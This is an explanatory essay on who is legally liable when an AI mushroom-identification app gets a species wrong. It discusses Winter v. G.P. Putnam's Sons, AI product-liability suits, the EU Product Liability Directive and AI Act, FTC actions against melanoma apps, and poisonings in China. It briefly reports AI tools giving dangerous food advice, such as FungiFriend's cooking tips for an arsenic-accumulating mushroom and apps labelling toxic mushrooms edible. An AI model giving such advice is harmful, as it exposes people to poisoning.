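Mushrooms also have hazards that depend on what happened to them before they were eaten. Cutler and colleagues note that in 2010 mushrooms exported from China turned out to exceed European limits on nicotine. Lum warns that bacteria can grow on dried mushrooms soaked at room temperature for more than about two hours. An app could remind users about soaking and cooking times, which would have helped the family with the undercooked bolete, but it can't check whether users follow the advice.

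The danger can even depend on who is eating. Some people become sensitive to the brown roll-rim mushroom after eating it, and a later meal can destroy their red blood cells and damage their kidneys. Nobody knows how many meals this takes. Someone who has eaten the mushroom safely for years may therefore have good reason to trust the identification and their own experience, but still be at risk from the next meal.

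## Who is legally responsible for a wrong identification

In 1991, a US appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on it. The developer of an identification app probably has less protection, because the app identifies the mushroom for the user and some US courts now treat AI software as a product. In the European Union, a law that applies from 9 December 2026 makes developers liable for defective software even if they were careful. A poisoned user will still have to prove that the app was defective and that its answer led to the illness, which is hard once the mushroom has been eaten.

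### The mushroom encyclopedia

In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They sued G. P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought copies from a British publisher and sold them in the United States but had not written or edited the text. They alleged that the book gave misleading information about identifying the deadliest species. The Ninth Circuit held in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) that Putnam would not be liable even if the allegation was true.

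One claim was for *strict liability*, under which the seller of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, however careful the seller was. The judges answered that a book's ideas are not a product, though its paper and print may be. They feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they were liable for every resulting injury. The plaintiffs proposed limiting the rule to books that teach dangerous physical activities, but the judges doubted that anyone could clearly distinguish such books from others.

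The other main claim was negligence, which requires a duty to take care. The judges found that publishers have no duty to check the facts in their books. Putnam didn't have to print a warning either, because it couldn't have known what to warn about without checking the text.

The plaintiffs' stronger argument compared the mushroom encyclopedia to aeronautical charts, which several courts had already treated as products. Both depict nature, and people use both in dangerous activities. But the Ninth Circuit considered a chart a technical tool, like a compass, and the encyclopedia more like a book on how to use a compass. The judges added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product. This was an aside, since the case didn't involve software, but it would help anyone suing an app developer.

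### Is an app a book or a compass?

The reader of a field guide has to compare a mushroom with the descriptions and decide what it is, whereas an app identifies the mushroom from a photograph. The judges gave the example of a compass that malfunctions and leads its owner over a cliff. An app that labels a death cap "paddy straw mushroom" fails in much the same way.

A developer could reply that charts present measured data, while identifying a living thing from a picture takes judgement, as writing a field guide does. An app's descriptions would count as ideas in print. A ranked list with pictures of lookalikes also leaves the comparison to the user, and a chatbot's answer looks even more like ordinary speech.

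An app whose classifier gets the species wrong is more like a faulty compass than a book. It is more like a book when the species is right but the text about it is wrong, as when Meta's FungiFriend suggested ways to cook a mushroom that accumulates arsenic. An app that shows only a name and the word "edible" would be the hardest to defend as an expression of ideas.

*Winter* is also a weaker defence against a negligence claim for a developer than for a publisher. Putnam only distributed someone else's text, whereas a developer chooses the training data, the threshold and the words on the screen. The judges accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check, and contrasted Putnam with the magazine *Good Housekeeping*, which a court had held liable for a defective product that carried its guarantee seal. A developer who advertises an app's accuracy is closer to the magazine than Putnam was.

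### Recent US cases about AI

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of the chatbot app Character A.I. over her son's death. The defendants called the app a service, but a federal court in Florida treated it as a product because she alleged harm from its design (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). In 2025, the court let her strict liability claim go ahead without deciding whether the app was defective. The claim covered defects in the app but not the ideas it expressed, a distinction much like the one in *Winter*.

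Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents *Garcia* as part of a wider move towards judging software by its function and design. On 25 March 2026, a jury found for the plaintiff in another case about algorithmic design. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* calls that verdict a watershed whatever happens on appeal.

The law is still unsettled. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have usually treated software as a service and may not extend strict liability to language models. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in a group of consolidated cases, and according to the National Law Review, that description would be decisive if a court accepted it. OpenAI has also invoked the constitutional protection of free speech, which helped the publisher Putnam. A woman whose husband died in a mass shooting is contesting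 that defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI may be the closest parallel to a claim by a poisoned forager. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegation that wrong medical advice from ChatGPT made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. A forager might similarly claim that they relied on a wrong answer and got treatment too late.

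Even if an app counts as a product, the plaintiff must still prove it was defective. In many states, that means showing a safer design was feasible. The FungiCLEF results would be useful evidence, because a stricter threshold alone made one team's program much safer. A developer who had never tried a stricter threshold would struggle to argue that no safer design existed.

### Europe's new liability law

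The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December). The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products.

An update could bring an app already on sale under the new rules if the change is a "substantial modification". Broadly, this means a change that the developer's original risk assessment didn't foresee and that creates or increases a danger. Adding edibility labels to an app that had only named species could qualify.

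A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no known progress. Germany's new law covers apps and AI from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). But Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a user generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company.

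The rules cover free apps that are supplied commercially, which can include apps supplied in return for personal data. They exempt free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer project that publishes its classifier's code might not be liable under them.

The dispute in *Winter* could also arise under the directive. Under its preamble, software is a product but information is not. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) concerned an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on sore joints for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader who left it on her ankle for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, because the paper was only the medium for it.

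Identifying the mushroom is the app's own function, so a misidentification is much more plausibly a defect in the software than a misprint is in a newspaper. A developer could still argue that "edible" is also just advice about another object. An error in the app's written species guide would be closer to the one in the horseradish column. The ruling left other claims open, including those based on fault.

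Fault-based claims are harder to win. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made them easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back.

### What a poisoned user has to prove

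Under the new directive, the injured person must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. The injury is usually the easiest to prove, since hospital records will show liver failure. The claimant doesn't have to be the person who used the app, so a child who ate the mushrooms at dinner could also claim.

An app is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its presentation and foreseeable use. One wrong answer may not prove a defect, because every classifier makes mistakes and few people expect perfection. But people could reasonably expect an app that displays "edible" to be extremely reliable about death caps. Evidence that it labels 1 in 8 poisonous mushrooms edible would make a much stronger case than a single error.

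The developer is likely to hold that evidence. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order its disclosure, and the court must presume a defect if the developer does not comply. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but published tests have already shown that classifiers misidentify deadly species as edible ones.

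Causation may be the hardest part of a claim to prove. Even the French poison centres could seldom compare an app's answer with an expert's identification. Without the photograph and a record of the answer, a claimant may be unable to show that the app made the mistake. If the app correctly named a species that was then undercooked, there may be no case. The developer could also argue that the claimant would have eaten the mushroom anyway, as the experienced pickers in Wuhan might have.

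More than one company may have to pay. If a defect in another company's AI model made an app defective, the claimant can sue both the app's developer and the model's maker. The model's maker has a defence if the fault lay in the app's design, for instance because the developer had asked for a name without a warning. If the developer is outside the EU, the claimant may be able to sue an importer or representative inside it. An app store can become liable if it makes the average consumer believe that it supplies the app itself and then fails to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month.

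### What a disclaimer can and cannot do

Under the directive, a developer can't use its terms of service to exclude liability, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and developers should expect people to eat mushrooms that an app labels edible.

A disclaimer can still affect a case. It is part of the app's presentation, so an app that only names species and clearly tells users not to eat them creates lower expectations than one that advertises "Pick mushrooms with confidence!" A court may also reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, which could include ignoring a prominent warning. But the directive doesn't allow a reduction because of a third party's conduct. On that wording, a developer couldn't pay a poisoned child less because a parent ignored the warning, though it might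 try to recover some of the money from the parent.

### Rules that apply before anyone falls ill

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which don't include ordinary mushroom apps. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, essential services and policing. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device or machine, or if it helps keep such a product safe. An app that claimed to diagnose mushroom poisoning might qualify as a medical device, but identifying food is not a medical purpose. The developer of an identification app can therefore comply with the Act without testing the app on death caps. The Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, but this doesn't help users tell whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

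The Act's preamble describes the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, as a safety net for products outside the high-risk group. The regulation requires makers of consumer products to sell only safe ones, analyse the risks and report serious accidents to the authorities. It defines a product as "any item" without mentioning software, so whether it covers an app sold on its own is debatable. If it does, a breach of its safety requirements could also help a poisoned user's claim, because courts presume a product is defective when it breaches mandatory rules meant to prevent that kind of injury.

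### Policing the claim

Regulators can also take action over a developer's claims. In February 2015, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced cases against the marketers of two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole and entered some details, and the app rated their risk of melanoma as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the marketers had no adequate evidence that the apps could detect melanoma, particularly in its early stages.

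The FTC reached these settlements without having to find a patient with a missed cancer or show how the software had failed. The marketers who settled agreed not to claim that an app could detect or diagnose melanoma unless they had reliable scientific evidence, including tests on people. The settlement payments were $17,963 for MelApp and $3,930 for one group behind Mole Detective. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented because she thought the FTC was demanding too much evidence, which could keep useful health apps off the market.

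The same approach would suit mushroom apps. A regulator could ask the company that advertises 95.07% accuracy for the test behind that figure. It could also ask for the evidence behind the word "edible", which is a claim even when it appears only inside the app. The regulator could ask the same questions after every software update, without waiting for someone to be poisoned. But a company could delete the percentage from its advertisement without changing the classifier, and penalties this small would hardly deter a successful app.

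Ohlhausen's objection is weaker here, because a developer who needed strong evidence to label a mushroom "edible" could still sell an app that suggests names for people to study.

### App stores, incident reports and official warnings

App stores could enforce similar standards before an app goes on sale. Apple's review guidelines allow it to reject apps that risk physical harm, and they require apps to disclose the data and methods behind accuracy claims about health measurements. Google Play bans misleading or potentially harmful health functions, such as claiming to measure blood oxygen with an app alone. Identifying a mushroom is not a health measurement, however, and apps with unexplained accuracy figures have reached the stores.

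There is no dependable system for reporting the mistakes either. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers high-risk systems, which don't include ordinary mushroom apps. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news stories. Most reports of the 2026 poisonings don't name the tool, so readers can't learn from such a collection which product needs fixing or whether one product is responsible for several cases.

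Official responses to those poisonings have mostly been warnings to the public. In July 2026, the food safety office of Sichuan province said that AI could hardly give accurate verdicts and that even local people could make mistakes, People's Daily Health reported. In November, the state broadcaster CCTV News reported that another family of three, in Guizhou, had been poisoned in July after an AI classified their mushrooms as non-toxic, and it interviewed experts who advised against using AI for such decisions. Neither warning came with a new rule for developers or an order to withdraw a product.

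People's Daily Health reports that an unnamed company has publicly said a picture alone can't completely rule out poisonous lookalikes. If that company's tool later labeled a poisonous mushroom safe and someone was poisoned by eating it, the statement could help the injured person show that the company knew the risk.
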